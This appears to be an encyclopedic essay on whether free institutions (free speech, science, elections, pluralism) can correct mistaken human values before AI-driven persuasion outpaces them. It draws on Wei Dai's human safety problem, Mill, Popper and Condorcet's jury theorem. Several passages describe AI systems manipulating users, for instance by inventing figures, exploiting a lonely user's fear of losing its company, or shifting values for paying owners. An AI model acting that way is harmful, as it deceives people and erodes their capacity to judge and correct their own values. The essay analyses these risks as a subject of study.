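# Institutional self-correction of human values and the speed of AI-driven manipulation

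## The objection from institutions and the worry it answers

Institutional self-correction is the process by which a society uses its institutions to detect a value error, contest it and change its laws or practices. A value error is a widely held moral or political commitment that is mistaken by some stated standard. Some people argue that AI developers need not protect AI against mistaken or easily manipulated human values, because free speech, science, elections and pluralism will correct the mistakes in time. Others argue that AI could change people's values faster than institutions can respond, or could damage the institutions themselves.

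The law protected slavery in many countries. Opponents organised against it, and it lost that protection, by statute in some places and by war in others. People who trust institutions see this history as a reason for patience, but those who don't will ask how the campaign would have gone if every voter had talked daily through those decades with a fluent AI assistant that slaveholders had paid for, or with one that simply made each voter comfortable with the views he already held.

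### The human safety problem

The objection from institutions answers the human safety problem, the worry that human values and reasoning may fail under unusual or adversarial inputs, so that an AI that faithfully serves people can still lead to bad outcomes. Wei Dai, who writes on decision theory and AI safety, described this problem in two short forum posts, dated 13 and 16 December 2018 in *Human-AI Safety*, an index of posts on the subject.

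Wei Dai started from two known weaknesses of machine-learning systems. An adversarial example is an input that looks normal but makes a system fail, such as a photograph with slightly altered pixels that an image classifier mislabels. Distributional shift is the problem that arises when a system trained on one kind of input receives another. He saw no reason to expect human values to be free of similar faults, since people also form them in a narrow range of circumstances. In the discussion, he gave the example of a player who finds that a computer game has accidentally evolved creatures that seem sentient. The player must decide whether it is acceptable to switch the game off, whether saving it first helps even if the player never means to resume it, and whether it matters that identical creatures may be living in other copies. Leaving the game running could also be wrong, because if the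 creatures do not matter, it is using resources that could do some good elsewhere.

Part of the problem is that even aligned AIs, meaning AIs that try to do what their users want, could corrupt values without anyone intending it. They might give people so much power, or put them in such novel situations, that moral development cannot keep up. They might supply options that some part of human motivation cannot resist, such as more addictive forms of video games and social media. A system that tries to find out what a person most wants is in effect searching for inputs on which that person's judgement fails. And a user who asks for help with a moral question may receive an argument that is wrong but extremely persuasive. Wei Dai granted that inventors would produce new addictions without any AI, but objected that AI would by default bring such technologies forward faster than it improved anyone's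 understanding of how to handle them.

The rest of the problem is deliberate manipulation. In a world with many AIs, some unaligned and some working for different owners, each owner has an incentive to use AI to shift other people's values in a direction that suits the owner, even when those people lose more than the owner gains. Wei Dai also thought this kind of manipulation was easier to carry out than to defend against.

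### Persuasion, manipulation and value drift

These examples involve different processes, and evidence about one may have little relevance to another. Persuasion is any attempt to change someone's view by communication, honest or not. If a campaign against the death penalty has a chatbot present accurate figures on deterrence to someone who supports the penalty, the chatbot is persuading. Manipulation is persuasion that works by deceiving people or bypassing their judgement. The chatbot manipulates if it invents the figures or exploits a lonely user's fear of losing its company.

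Value drift is a gradual change in people's values that no one has examined and that may be unintended. Suppose someone asks an AI assistant every day how to word difficult messages, takes the smoother wording each time, and after some years values tact over candour. No one argued for this change, and it may or may not be a loss. Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at Berkeley and later a research scientist at Google DeepMind, pointed out in *Alignment Newsletter 38* that value drift in the literal sense can be good or bad, and that he wants his own stated preferences to change as he learns more.

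A moral argument that is wrong but persuasive fits these definitions poorly. If the system does not aim to deceive and the user weighs the argument carefully, the argument counts as persuasion, and a rule against manipulation would not cover it.

### What other researchers replied in 2018

Almost no one who replied to Wei Dai denied that people behave badly on some inputs. The respondents disagreed about how well people can cope with such inputs and whose job it is to help.

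Shah thought the comparison with machine learning was weaker than it looks. He expected quick, intuitive value judgements to be "horribly wrong" anywhere outside present-day environments. But people can also reason explicitly and know something about the limits of their own knowledge, so they should be able to notice when they face the equivalent of an adversarial example. Wei Dai agreed that explicit reasoning might well converge on correct judgements, given enough time and discussion with friendly people. But he thought it is often wrong in the short and even the medium run, and might eventually converge only for the few who are especially good at it. Intuition and reasoning can check each other, but motivated thinking can bias both in the same direction. He suggested that this safeguard holds much of the time against other humans, though it failed with Nazism, conspiracy theories and cults,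 and that it would probably not hold against a stronger optimiser. Shah on balance agreed that persuasive wrong arguments probably exist. He added that explicit reasoning has worked well in environments far from those humans evolved in, whereas image classifiers fail on pictures very close to those they were trained on.

Time matters a great deal in this exchange. Wei Dai's concession almost describes what free institutions provide, namely opportunities to argue at length with people who are not trying to deceive you. But he doubted that people would get the time to use those opportunities.

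Another commenter, cousin_it, took the opposite view, that reflection is dangerous and instinct keeps it in check. Someone reasoning from a grand theory of society may conclude that a class of people should be killed, but feel instinctively that this is wrong. Wei Dai came to think that reflection and instinct should check each other.

Shah also suggested that researchers who improve safety step by step alongside capabilities do not have to deal with the problem yet and can "outsource it to the future". Wei Dai replied that they should at least acknowledge that the problem exists and needs solving, and Shah agreed. Shah was similarly optimistic in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, an August 2019 interview. He gave a very rough 90 per cent chance that advanced AI would not cause human extinction by optimising against people, even without further effort from those who work on AI for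 the sake of the long-term future. His main reason was that AI will probably develop gradually, which lets researchers correct systems as they go. This argument about engineers finding faults in machines applies to faults in human values only if people can recognise those faults, and a person whose values have shifted may see nothing to correct.

One commenter, who described himself as a leading proponent of one approach to making AIs try to do what their users want, accepted the basic claim and attributed the disagreement to a mild difference over how important and tractable various problems are. He thought his own skills were more useful elsewhere. He also asked what the analogy with machine learning added. Wei Dai answered that it had changed how he thought about human failures. He had assumed they were like software bugs, which cause trouble in rare cases, but now thought that people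 behave sensibly only in a small region of possible inputs and badly outside it.

Shah doubted whether value corruption deserved special attention among the harms competing AIs might do. Wei Dai answered that AIs may turn out to be very good at cooperating, which would resolve most such conflicts, but that the terms would reflect the balance of power among them. That balance may favour people with simple values over people who are morally uncertain. Shah called this plausible in *Alignment Newsletter 38* but was not confident either way.

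One sceptic asked how a value system could be mistaken at all, since in alignment it is itself the standard. Wei Dai had no formal answer. He thought it wrong to treat whatever a person's values produce in alien situations as that person's real values, and he hoped philosophical reasoning could show how to extend the parts that make more sense. Because of this difficulty, the definition of a value error has to mention a stated standard.

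Institutions were a minor topic in these discussions. One commenter listed changes to institutions and policy among the ways to reduce the risk of value corruption, such as changes to default settings in potentially manipulative technologies. The commenter also predicted that AI systems will eventually do most of the work on the problem, but warned that a lot of damage could happen first.

### The objection in numbered form

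The case for relying on institutions can be put as an argument with four premises:

1. Societies make value errors.
2. Free institutions enable people to detect these errors and reverse them.
3. They will go on doing so with AI present.
4. They will do so before the harm becomes irreversible.
5. So alignment need not solve the human safety problem itself.

This objection is a reconstruction. Various writers defend parts of it, and someone may well defend the whole. Hanazawa's *Lessons from the Invention of Law*, an essay written in dialogue with Anthropic's model Claude, is the closest in spirit. Hanazawa also trusts institutions but reaches a different conclusion.

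The evidence for premise 1 is historical, and few would dispute it once we have a standard to judge by. Hanazawa lists legal slavery, the exclusion of women from the vote and the Inquisition, all of which law once upheld as correct. He does not call them errors, on the ground that this is itself a value judgement, and records only that the institutions changed. This is not enough to support the objection, because if we know only that institutions change, we have no reason to expect them to change for the better.

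Premise 2 depends on the record of past reversals and on the correction lag in each, which is the time between a stated starting point, such as the first organised objection, and a stated end point, such as a change in law. Correction works through a feedback loop, in which an output returns as an input. A bad law produces victims and critics, whose complaints put pressure on the legislature to amend it. This kind of loop shrinks an error, but others enlarge it, as when a government censors the critics of its censorship. Hanazawa qualifies the premise, arguing that peaceful change was possible because nobody held overwhelming power, and that the corrective loop stopped working under dictatorship and censorship. If that is right, the historical record supports premise 2 only for societies in which power stays dispersed.

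AI enters the argument at premise 3. Experiments on persuasion are relevant to this premise because institutions correct errors through citizens who form their own views. Their results can be stated as a percentage-point effect, the shift in average agreement on a 0 to 100 scale compared with a control group. A shift in the laboratory may not appear in public opinion, so field evidence has to be weighed separately. Hanazawa worries more about the process of correction than about the voters. Earlier technologies each played a role in one part of that process: printing spread information, bureaucracy carried out decisions, and the internet gave more people a way to object. AI can select the information, pick out the objections, assist the judges and draft the amendments. If its role is opaque and concentrated in few hands, people may believe that they are correcting their institutions after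 they have lost the ability to do so. Hanazawa also observes that neither Stalin nor Mao could follow a whole nation's conversations in real time, a limit that may not apply to a ruler with AI. These arguments are about what is possible, as Hanazawa acknowledges, so they give a reason to test premise 3 but not to reject it.

Premise 4 compares two speeds, and it fails if lock-in comes first, meaning that a set of beliefs or values becomes dominant and evidence or argument can no longer dislodge it. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) points out that human institutions adapt more slowly than AI advances, and concludes that existing systems alone will not make AI safe by default. It compares AI with commercial aviation, which now has about one fatal accident in 16 million flights. That record took decades to achieve, with deaths per distance travelled falling by roughly a factor of 100 over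 50 years, or by half every seven or eight years. Errors in aviation are also easier to correct than errors in values, because everyone notices a crash and agrees that it is bad, while people who hold a mistaken value think they are right.

Hanazawa puts less weight on speed. Nuclear weapons, the internet and financial crises all sped up social change, and inspectors, courts and legislatures still found ways to respond. On this view, premise 4 is doubtful mainly if premise 3 is.

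The conclusion doesn't follow from the four premises alone. It also assumes that the design of AI doesn't affect whether institutions keep working. If AI filters the news and drafts the laws, its designers have already affected whether premise 3 holds, whatever they intended. Hanazawa therefore gives alignment the job of building AI whose judgements people can contest and correct, and which takes part in public decisions as an expert witness, never as the judge. *AI things that are perhaps as important as human controlled* proposes working on the wisdom of AIs as well as on governance, for instance by preparing them to reason about difficult, high-stakes philosophical questions. It ranks its technical approaches and finds that those with the largest potential benefits are the least tractable.

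These difficulties restore some of the objection's force. Wei Dai himself has argued that defence against AI-powered persuasion may depend on understanding how philosophical reasoning works, which could take at least several decades. He concludes that AI development may need a long pause. A defender of institutions could instead conclude that a technical solution is no more likely than a political one to arrive in time.

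### Free speech as a guard against lock-in

The most direct defence of liberal institutions in this debate comes from a forum exchange between Richard Ngo and Wei Dai about what humanity should do while it remains unsure of its values. Ngo, who had earlier written the essay series *Replacing Fear*, argued that anyone who takes Wei Dai's interim strategy seriously, leaving aside the risk of extinction, ends up close to the priorities of classical liberals. They oppose expansionist powers such as the Nazis, which prevents global lock-in. They uphold democracy against domestic political lock-in and free speech against ideological lock-in, and they favour economic and technological growth because it gives later generations more options. Ngo attributed the resemblance to the fact that some rules of thumb are good for many purposes, so people reach them from different directions.

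Wei Dai granted "some overlap" on free speech and on preventing lock-in, but thought calling this convergence was a stretch. One of his main aims is for more people to base their moral development on careful philosophical reasoning, which standard liberalism does not include. He also asked whether the liberal rules are robust enough without an explicit principle behind them, such as the value of keeping moral options open, to guide people in adjusting the rules when circumstances change. This question matters a good deal for premise 3, because free speech became a safeguard when nearly all speakers were human. Someone who values it only as a rule of thumb has little basis for deciding whether it should cover a million automated accounts.

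Ngo also worried that more philosophy might well mean more premature commitment. He observed that intellectuals have often been the fiercest believers in detailed systems such as communism, while most other people took them less seriously. Wei Dai objected that Ngo was confusing careful reasoning with intellectual life in general, though he conceded that a little more philosophical thinking can leave people worse off than none. Ngo therefore defends premise 2 and the view that liberal institutions are a better safeguard than philosophers, but not the conclusion that AI developers need do nothing to protect human values.

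## How free speech, science, elections and pluralism correct errors

Premise 2 of the objection, that free institutions enable people to detect and reverse value errors, depends on how well the mechanisms behind it work. Free speech, science, elections and pluralism (the coexistence of groups that live by different values) all need an error signal, meaning some sign that a belief or practice is mistaken. Someone then has to notice the signal and contest the existing view, and a law or custom has to change as a result. These institutions differ considerably in what counts as a signal and in the kinds of mistakes they miss.

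### Free speech

The best-known account of free speech as a means of correction is in John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). Mill thought that ninety-nine people in a hundred are incapable of judging a question that is not self-evident, and that the hundredth is capable only by comparison. If people nevertheless hold mostly sensible opinions, he argued, it is because they can correct their mistakes "by discussion and experience". He thought experience was not enough on its own, because people need discussion to work out what most facts mean.

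*Who Checks the Fact-Checkers?*, a paper on AI and misinformation, includes European Medicines Agency figures that come to about 0.001 reported deaths for every 100 doses of COVID-19 vaccine. These deaths followed vaccination but may have had other causes, and a reader who does not know this could take an accurate number as evidence that the vaccine is deadly. The number improves people's opinions only if someone explains it and others are free to challenge the explanation.

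The sign of an error in values is usually a complaint from someone it harms. Suppose the law gives a husband control of his wife's earnings. A wife whose husband spends her wages on drink knows something about this law that its supporters may never have considered. She or an ally argues in public that the law is unjust, its defenders answer, and people who had not thought about the matter hear both sides. If enough of them change their minds, the practice stops being respectable. But speech alone changes only opinion, so legislators or judges still have to change the law.

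Mill expected free discussion to persuade "the calmer and more disinterested bystander" rather than the two opposing sides. He admitted that it often makes sectarian feeling worse, since people reject a truth more violently when they hear it from an opponent. Free discussion should therefore work worst where nearly everyone has a stake in the answer, because there are few bystanders left to convince.

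Mill answered the objection that governments, which levy taxes and fight wars without being certain that they are right, may also suppress opinions they honestly believe to be harmful. He replied that treating an opinion as true because nobody has managed to refute it is very different from treating it as true in order to stop anyone from trying. He also rejected the claim that some beliefs are too useful to question, because their usefulness is itself a matter of opinion and needs just as much discussion. He chose moral and religious beliefs as his test cases because they were the least favourable to his argument. To show that wisdom and good intentions do not protect a censor from error, he cited the Roman emperor Marcus Aurelius, whom he considered the wisest and gentlest ruler of his age. On Mill's telling, Marcus authorised the persecution of Christians because he sincerely believed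 that their religion would dissolve society.

Free speech also affects how long a correction lasts. Mill argued that people who never hear a true opinion challenged come to hold it as a prejudice and gradually forget what it means. Such beliefs, he wrote, tend to give way before "the slightest semblance of an argument". A society that has abolished a practice and then stopped discussing why it was wrong may therefore be poorly prepared to answer someone who defends the practice fluently.

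All this depends on dissenters being heard, and the main failure of free speech is that some opinions never reach the public. Sometimes the law excludes them. English courts in Mill's day refused the evidence of anyone who did not profess belief in a God and an afterlife, and in 1857 a magistrates' court denied a foreigner justice against a thief for this reason. Mill pointed out that the rule excluded only honest atheists, since a dishonest one could lie about his beliefs. More often the obstacle is social. People who depend on others for their income risk losing it if they express opinions that their employers and customers detest, and Mill thought that this stigma silenced more people in England than legal punishment did in many other countries. Their opinions survive in small circles, where they neither spread nor meet a serious reply. Abuse also silences people, mostly those in the minority,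 because a minority that insults the majority only damages its own cause.

Mill also rejected the belief that truth always defeats persecution. By his count, the Reformation broke out at least twenty times before Luther, and the authorities put it down each time. He thought the one real advantage of a true opinion is that people keep rediscovering it until it reappears at a favourable moment, which can take centuries. Mill therefore describes a way for societies to correct themselves but sets no upper limit on the correction lag. His evidence is a set of historical examples chosen to support an argument, so we can't use it to estimate how often free discussion succeeds.

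### Science

Scientists look for another kind of signal, a prediction that turns out to be false. The philosopher Karl Popper based his account of science on the idea that no number of favourable observations can prove a general claim, but a single counterexample can refute it once people accept the counterexample as genuine. Suppose a government bars an ethnic group from its universities because it believes that none of the group's members can master advanced mathematics. One member who earns a doctorate in mathematics abroad would disprove this.

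Real disputes are seldom settled so easily. The government can claim instead that members of the group are worse at mathematics on average, which no individual case refutes. It can also allege that the foreign university has low standards. Popper knew that people can always rescue a theory in this way, so he wanted scientists to state in advance what result would count against it. A critic then carries out the test and publishes the result, rivals check it for flaws and repeat the test, and the claim loses credibility if it keeps failing. Popper thought that objectivity comes from scientists criticising one another in public rather than from each scientist being impartial, since people attached to different theories have a motive to find each other's mistakes.

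The value of repeating a study depends on how different the second study is. Suppose a study has a 5 per cent chance of finding a difference between two groups where none exists. Two independent studies will both make this mistake only 0.25 per cent of the time. But if both teams use the same badly translated intelligence test, the second may well repeat the first's error, so its agreement is almost no evidence that the difference is real. Shared bias of this kind is the main reason science fails to correct itself, because a fault shared by every researcher in a field produces no disagreement to investigate.

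Rules meant to raise standards can add to the problem. *Who Checks the Fact-Checkers?* points out that makers of research technology influence what counts as good work when they market their latest equipment as the best. A general requirement such as replicability may then devalue the work of researchers who can't afford the equipment or don't need it, even though they may be the best placed to notice what everyone else has missed.

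Scientists' conclusions also have to reach citizens, most of whom cannot check them. The same paper gives several reasons for caution about simply deferring to expert consensus. Experts who disagree with a conclusion may accept it for practical purposes once they have had a fair hearing, so consensus does not always mean that everyone is convinced. Consensus also changes over time. The facts least likely to be revised, such as the double helix structure of DNA, are mostly not election issues, and experts are more likely to remain divided on harder questions. The paper therefore relies on "knowledge intermediaries", people who specialise in passing on what experts have found and who contest each other's versions. That is a reasonable answer, although it makes science depend on free speech when its findings enter politics.

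An even more important limit is that scientists can test the factual claims behind a value but not the value itself. The philosopher Sauer argues in *Moral Teleology* (2023) that social change is biased towards moral improvement. One mechanism he lists is that prejudices wither away after scientific findings debunk alleged differences between groups. Whether they do depends on how much the prejudice rested on the factual claim. Suppose an opponent of women's suffrage argues that women reason less well than men about politics, and that only people who reason well about politics should vote. Researchers can refute the claim about women's reasoning, but no experiment can test the claim about who should vote. An opponent who loses the factual argument may also object instead to the effect of women's suffrage on family life. Similarly, a biologist might show that an animal feels pain but can't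 measure how much that pain ought to matter to us.

Science can therefore help correct value errors, but only by disproving the factual claims used to justify them. Someone who sincerely held a value because of a false belief may then give it up, while someone who held it for other reasons has to state those reasons openly, where others can argue with them.

### Elections

In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), Popper asked how people can organise their institutions so that bad or incompetent rulers do not do too much damage. He thought political philosophers had spent too long asking who should rule. By his criterion, a government is democratic if citizens can remove it without bloodshed, for example at a general election, whereas removing a tyranny takes a successful revolution.

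On this account, the error signal is voters' dissatisfaction. Voters need to recognise that things have gone badly, but they don't need to know what a good policy would look like. Opposition parties have an incentive to notice this dissatisfaction because it could help them win office, and they campaign against the government's record. If the government loses, its replacement can repeal what it did, and a government that fears losing may change course before the vote. The process depends on an honest count, an opposition that is free to organise, and rulers who leave office when they lose.

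Elections are a crude way to correct errors. Someone who votes against a government because of rising prices also votes against its prison policy, which they may not have thought about. An injustice that few voters notice can survive many changes of government.

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, made a stronger claim for majority voting in 1785. Suppose a group must choose between two options, one of which is correct by a standard that does not depend on the vote. Suppose also that each voter has the same chance, above one half, of being right, and that voters are right or wrong independently of one another. By Condorcet's jury theorem, the chance of a correct majority then rises as the group grows (for odd numbers of voters, which rule out ties) and approaches certainty.

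If 101 independent voters are each right 55 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 84 per cent of the time. A correct majority requires at least 51 correct votes. The average number of correct votes is between 55 and 56, and the standard deviation, a measure of how far the result typically strays from the average, is 5. The majority is therefore wrong only when the result is about one standard deviation or more below average, which happens about 16 per cent of the time. A larger group can be more accurate even if each voter is less accurate. If 10,001 independent voters are each right only 51 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 98 per cent of the time, so even someone who shares Mill's low view of the public could accept Condorcet's conclusion.

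The same arithmetic works against the majority if each of the 101 voters is right only 45 per cent of the time. The majority is then right only about 16 per cent of the time, and adding voters lowers that figure. With 1,001 such voters, the majority is right less than once in a thousand votes. The jury theorem therefore gives no reason to trust a majority when the typical voter is more likely to be wrong than right, as with a value error that most people have learned from childhood.

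#### When voters make the same mistakes

Independence is the more fragile assumption. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), votes can be statistically dependent even if no voter influences another, because common causes such as shared reports, language and concepts affect many voters at once. A secret ballot therefore doesn't guarantee independence, even though it stops voters from copying each other's votes. When many voters read the same misleading report, a mistake by one makes it more likely that others are mistaken too. If most voters use the same AI system every day, that could have a similar effect.

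A rough calculation shows how much this matters. The variance of the share of correct votes, which is the square of its standard deviation, is p(1 − p)/n if n voters are independent and each is right with probability p. If every pair of voters has a correlation of r, the variance is larger by a factor of 1 + (n − 1)r. The share of correct votes therefore varies as much as it would among a smaller number of independent voters, namely

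n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

For 101 voters and a correlation of 0.1, the number of equivalent independent voters is 101 divided by 11, or roughly 9. Nine independent voters who are each right 55 per cent of the time produce a correct majority about 62 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for 101 independent voters. Adding more voters hardly helps, because the number of equivalent independent voters approaches 1/r as the electorate grows. At a correlation of 0.1, fifty million voters are equivalent to about ten independent ones.

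These figures are approximate, because two groups with the same variance can have different chances of a correct majority, depending largely on where the correlation comes from. In one well-known model, each voter sometimes copies an opinion leader. Suppose that 100 voters copy a single leader a little under a third of the time and otherwise judge independently, and that the leader and the voters' own judgements are right 55 per cent of the time. The correlation between any two voters is again 0.1, but the copied votes almost always decide the result, so the majority is right only about as often as the leader, 55 per cent of the time. An electorate that gets its errors from one dominant source can therefore do considerably worse than the 62 per cent figure suggests.

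Theorists have tried to rescue the independence assumption by considering each situation separately and holding fixed the evidence and influences that all its voters share. The remaining differences between voters may well be independent. But this endangers the theorem's other assumption, that each voter is more likely to be right than wrong, because in some situations the shared evidence is misleading, as when a witness lies convincingly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore prefers a version of the theorem in which voters tend to be competent but need not be so every time. Larger groups are still more reliable than smaller ones, but even an enormous group is fallible. Leaving aside evidence that points neither way, its chance of being right approaches the chance that the shared evidence is good. If the evidence favours the right answer on seven issues out of ten, a very large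 electorate will be right on about seven and wrong by a large margin on the other three, so a landslide does not prove that the majority is right.

Free speech and elections can work together even though discussion makes voters' judgements less independent. Some democratic theorists have objected to the jury theorem because it seems to put the two at odds, by implying that voters should avoid talking to each other. Discussion gives people more sources in common, which correlates their votes, but it also gives each of them more sources, which usually improves their judgement. Suppose discussion leaves voters with a correlation of 0.1 but raises each one's chance of being right from 55 to 65 per cent. By the same approximation, the 101 voters now reach a correct majority about 83 per cent of the time, almost as often as if they had never talked and had voted independently. Discussion can also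 spread misleading evidence or start a cascade in which people adopt an opinion because others have. Whether it helps an electorate depends on whether what people learn from it outweighs the mistakes they copy from each other.

#### Whether voters are looking for the right answer

The theorem requires only that some standard exists independently of the vote. Many critics doubt that political or moral questions have correct answers, but a society may have created the standard itself, as long as it did so before the vote. For example, we could ask whether voters recognise that a law violates their constitution's promise of equal treatment. This fits the definition of a value error as a mistake by a stated standard. Someone who thinks a decision is right because the majority made it can't use the theorem, but he also can't say that elections correct value errors, because on his view a majority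 never makes any.

At a cattle fair in 1906, visitors guessed the slaughtered weight of an ox, and the scientist Francis Galton found that their median guess was within 0.8 per cent of the true weight. This is a favourite example of the wisdom of crowds, but weighing the ox settled the question, and the visitors had no reason to want the animal to be lighter than it was. Slaveholders, by contrast, had a large financial interest in the belief that slavery was acceptable.

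The main failure of elections is that a majority may benefit from the error. People often vote for what suits them, and versions of the jury theorem cover this case too. If people judge their own interests fairly well, and their mistakes are independent enough, a majority vote tends to select the option that is better for most of them. But it doesn't account for how much each person gains or loses. Suppose a law gives 60 people £10 each and costs another 40 people £100 each. If everyone fully understands the law and votes in their own interest, it passes by 60 votes to 40, although the group as a whole loses £3,400.

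No amount of information would change this result, because nobody has made a factual mistake. The losers can vote against the government at every election and never remove it. If they can't vote, as many victims of past value errors couldn't, elections don't reflect their losses at all. They have to persuade some of the majority to vote against self-interest, which takes argument, or find a court that will overrule the majority. Mill thought that on the great open questions of politics, whichever opinion is in the minority at a given time deserves special encouragement, because it represents "the neglected interests". Elections alone don't provide that encouragement.

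### Pluralism

In a later chapter of *On Liberty*, Mill extended his argument from opinions to ways of life. He argued that while people's knowledge is imperfect, they should see "different experiments of living" as well as hear different opinions, so that anyone who wishes can find out in practice what a way of life is worth. He limited this freedom to conduct that does not injure others. He expected few experiments to improve on existing practice, but thought human life would stagnate without those few.

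Suppose most people in a country believe that two women can't raise happy children together. A few couples try it anyway. The evidence is how their children turn out, and neighbours, teachers and relatives notice it first, including some who shared the common belief. They can contest the belief by pointing to a family they know, which may have more effect than a philosophical argument. Other couples follow, and eventually the law may recognise such families. Sauer also counts such experiments among the mechanisms of moral progress, because they show workable alternatives to norms that people saw as natural and inevitable.

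Federal systems allow the same thing on a larger scale. The American judge Louis Brandeis argued in 1932 that a single state can serve as a laboratory and try new social and economic policies without risk to the rest of the country. If a state abolishes the death penalty and its murder rate does not rise, legislators elsewhere have some reason to doubt that executions prevent murder. The comparison is never a controlled experiment, since states that abolish the penalty may differ in many other ways from those that keep it, but it gives a country better evidence than debating a policy nobody has tried.

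People can also signal a problem by leaving, even if they have no vote or platform. A government may notice the loss of its doctors and engineers sooner than it would notice a petition. But as the economist Albert Hirschman pointed out in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), those who care most about an organisation's quality may be the first to leave when it declines, and those who remain are then less likely to complain.

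Like science, comparing outcomes across regions can't establish which outcomes people should care about. Suppose one region makes divorce easier and the number of divorces rises. Both sides will accept the figures, but opponents will regard them as proof that the reform has failed, while supporters will say that it has freed thousands of people from miserable marriages. Variation between regions can still refute a prediction, such as that the children of divorced parents will starve, and make an unfamiliar arrangement less frightening. Living alongside people who have chosen differently may also lead some people to reconsider which outcomes they care about.

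*The Open Society as an Enemy* (Alexander, 2024) describes a similar method for governments, which Popper defended and called piecemeal social engineering. A reformer tackles the most urgent evils one at a time through many small experiments, such as a new tax or a new form of insurance, and learns from the results. A mistake then does limited damage, and people can agree that something is an evil even if they disagree about what a perfect society would be. By contrast, Popper thought that rebuilding society from a single blueprint requires more knowledge than anyone has and tends to end in dictatorship.

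Soviet central planning shows what happens when feedback from below has no effect. Alexander recounts that if the plan called for 1,000 coffins in an area and only 800 people died, the funeral directors had to make the other 200 anyway. Planners also measured success by the quantity of raw materials used, so workers made heavier and heavier chandeliers, until they were in danger of pulling out of the ceiling. Many people could see that this was absurd, but they had no authority to depart from the plan, and the planners could not have processed every local change in time.

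Alexander shares Popper's doubts about blueprints but objects that some problems are too closely connected to solve separately. He borrows a picture from evolutionary biology, in which each possible set of policies is a point in a landscape and its height represents how well society does under it. A reformer who accepts only small improvements climbs the nearest hill and stops at the top, even if there is a much higher mountain across the valley. Suppose a society keeps women out of both universities and professions. A cautious government opens the universities, finds a few years later that female graduates can't get work, and decides the reform was a waste of money. The result might have been very different if it had opened the professions at the same time. Alexander recommends considering connected problems together and changing several policies at once, without trying to rebuild everything.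 If he is right, even an honest comparison of small experiments may confirm people in a value error, because each step away from it looks like a failure when taken alone.

Pluralism fails mainly when groups stop learning from each other. Diversity corrects errors only if people in one group know how others live and think it matters to their own lives. Groups that read different newspapers, marry among themselves and regard each other as enemies may learn nothing from their differences, however large. Each hears about the other's failures and attributes the other's successes to luck or lies. The freedom to leave can make the separation worse, since people who disagree with their neighbours may move to a place where everyone agrees with them. A region may also use its independence to protect an error from outside criticism, and the people harmed by the error may be those least able to leave,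 such as children.

This failure can also happen less visibly, when the groups themselves disappear. Mill complained that it no longer occurred to his contemporaries to have any inclination except for what was customary. In such a society, experiments in living are rare even if nobody forbids them, because hardly anyone wants to try one. Most people are satisfied with how they live, and because they see no alternative, they have little reason to think they are making a mistake.

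### How far the institutions can cover for each other

A defender of premise 2 can admit all these failures and reply that a free society does not depend on any one institution. Voters who benefit from an injustice may still feel ashamed when they read about it, and someone in another country may not share a prejudice held by a whole profession. If each of the four institutions has a 20 per cent chance of missing a particular value error, and their failures are independent, all four will miss it only about once in 600 cases.

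That estimate relies on the same assumption as Condorcet's theorem and is open to the same doubt. The institutions share many members and depend on each other. Voters depend on journalists and scientists for information, scientists depend on elected governments for money, and small communities depend on courts and legislatures to leave them alone. A prejudice that nearly everyone shares can affect all four institutions at once. In that case, the chance that they all miss the error may be much closer to 20 per cent than to one in 600.

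The same connections can preserve a correction. Sauer argues that moral progress happens in institutions more than in individual minds, because institutions store what one generation has learned and pass it on to the next. A child who grows up under a law against slavery doesn't have to discover for himself that slavery is wrong. But institutions can store errors equally well. Slave states in America denied enslaved people the vote and punished them for running away, and several made it a crime to teach them to read. So although enslaved people knew the most about slavery, the public heard their complaints largely through those who had escaped and allies who had never been enslaved.

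## How to tell a correction from mere change

Institutions can store errors as well as corrections, so we need a standard to tell them apart. Without one, premise 2 of the objection fails, because institutions have changed people's values without correcting them. The worry about AI fails too, since nobody could say that a society whose values changed through AI had ended up worse than one whose values changed through newspapers and elections.

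Using the values we hold now to tell a correction from mere change is circular, because every society that measures the past by its present values will find that it has improved. If AI talked a society into accepting slavery again, its members would look back on abolition as a mistake.

Philosophers and AI researchers have proposed at least four ways to tell a correction from mere change, and two examples help to compare them. The first is the abolition of slavery. In the second, which is imaginary, most people in a country come to believe over ten years that factory farming is wrong, nearly all of them through conversations with AI assistants, and their parliament bans it. Anyone who welcomes this result can imagine the assistants instead leading people to believe that animal suffering does not matter.

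### Convergence across societies

Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. Michael Huemer's *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism* (2016) presents the historical spread of liberal values as evidence for this view. He defines these values as the moral equality of persons, respect for individual dignity, and opposition to gratuitous violence and coercion. Europe's murder rate fell from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3 today. No country was a genuine democracy by modern standards in 1800, but by 2016 about half were. Aristotle saw nothing wrong with waging war to capture slaves, but slavery is now illegal in every country.

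Huemer gives three reasons to think this trend is not random: the changes fit a single coherent outlook, they have continued in one direction for centuries, and they have affected nearly every society. If each change had a separate explanation, for instance that slavery did not suit industrial economies, it would be a coincidence that torture, conquest and the exclusion of women from voting lost support in the same period. He concludes that liberal values spread because they are correct.

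Moral facts presumably can't cause people to act, so this conclusion needs a mechanism. On Huemer's account, most people absorb the values of their society, but a few are slightly less biased and see slightly beyond those values. John Locke, for example, argued for tolerating other religions but did not extend toleration to atheists. Such reformers tend to prevail because they reason better than their opponents and because reflective people more often become writers, teachers and leaders. The next generation starts from the reformers' views. The injustice of slavery made abolition predictable without causing it, given that moral beliefs tend to become more accurate and that people tend to abolish what they consider seriously unjust.

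The blogger Scott Alexander replied to Huemer in a dialogue, *Contra Huemer On Morals*. His sceptical character points out that the West colonised very little before about 1450 and a great deal afterwards, so an observer in 1750 could have identified colonialism as the direction of history and declared it an objective moral truth. Huemer has a partial answer. People admired conquest long before 1450, so the observer may have been seeing an old value that better ships allowed people to act on. He could add that colonialism favours the group that practises it, whereas belief in the equality of all persons goes against the biases we would expect from culture and evolution. But that reply uses the absence of bias to support the conclusion, so the direction of the trend adds much less support.

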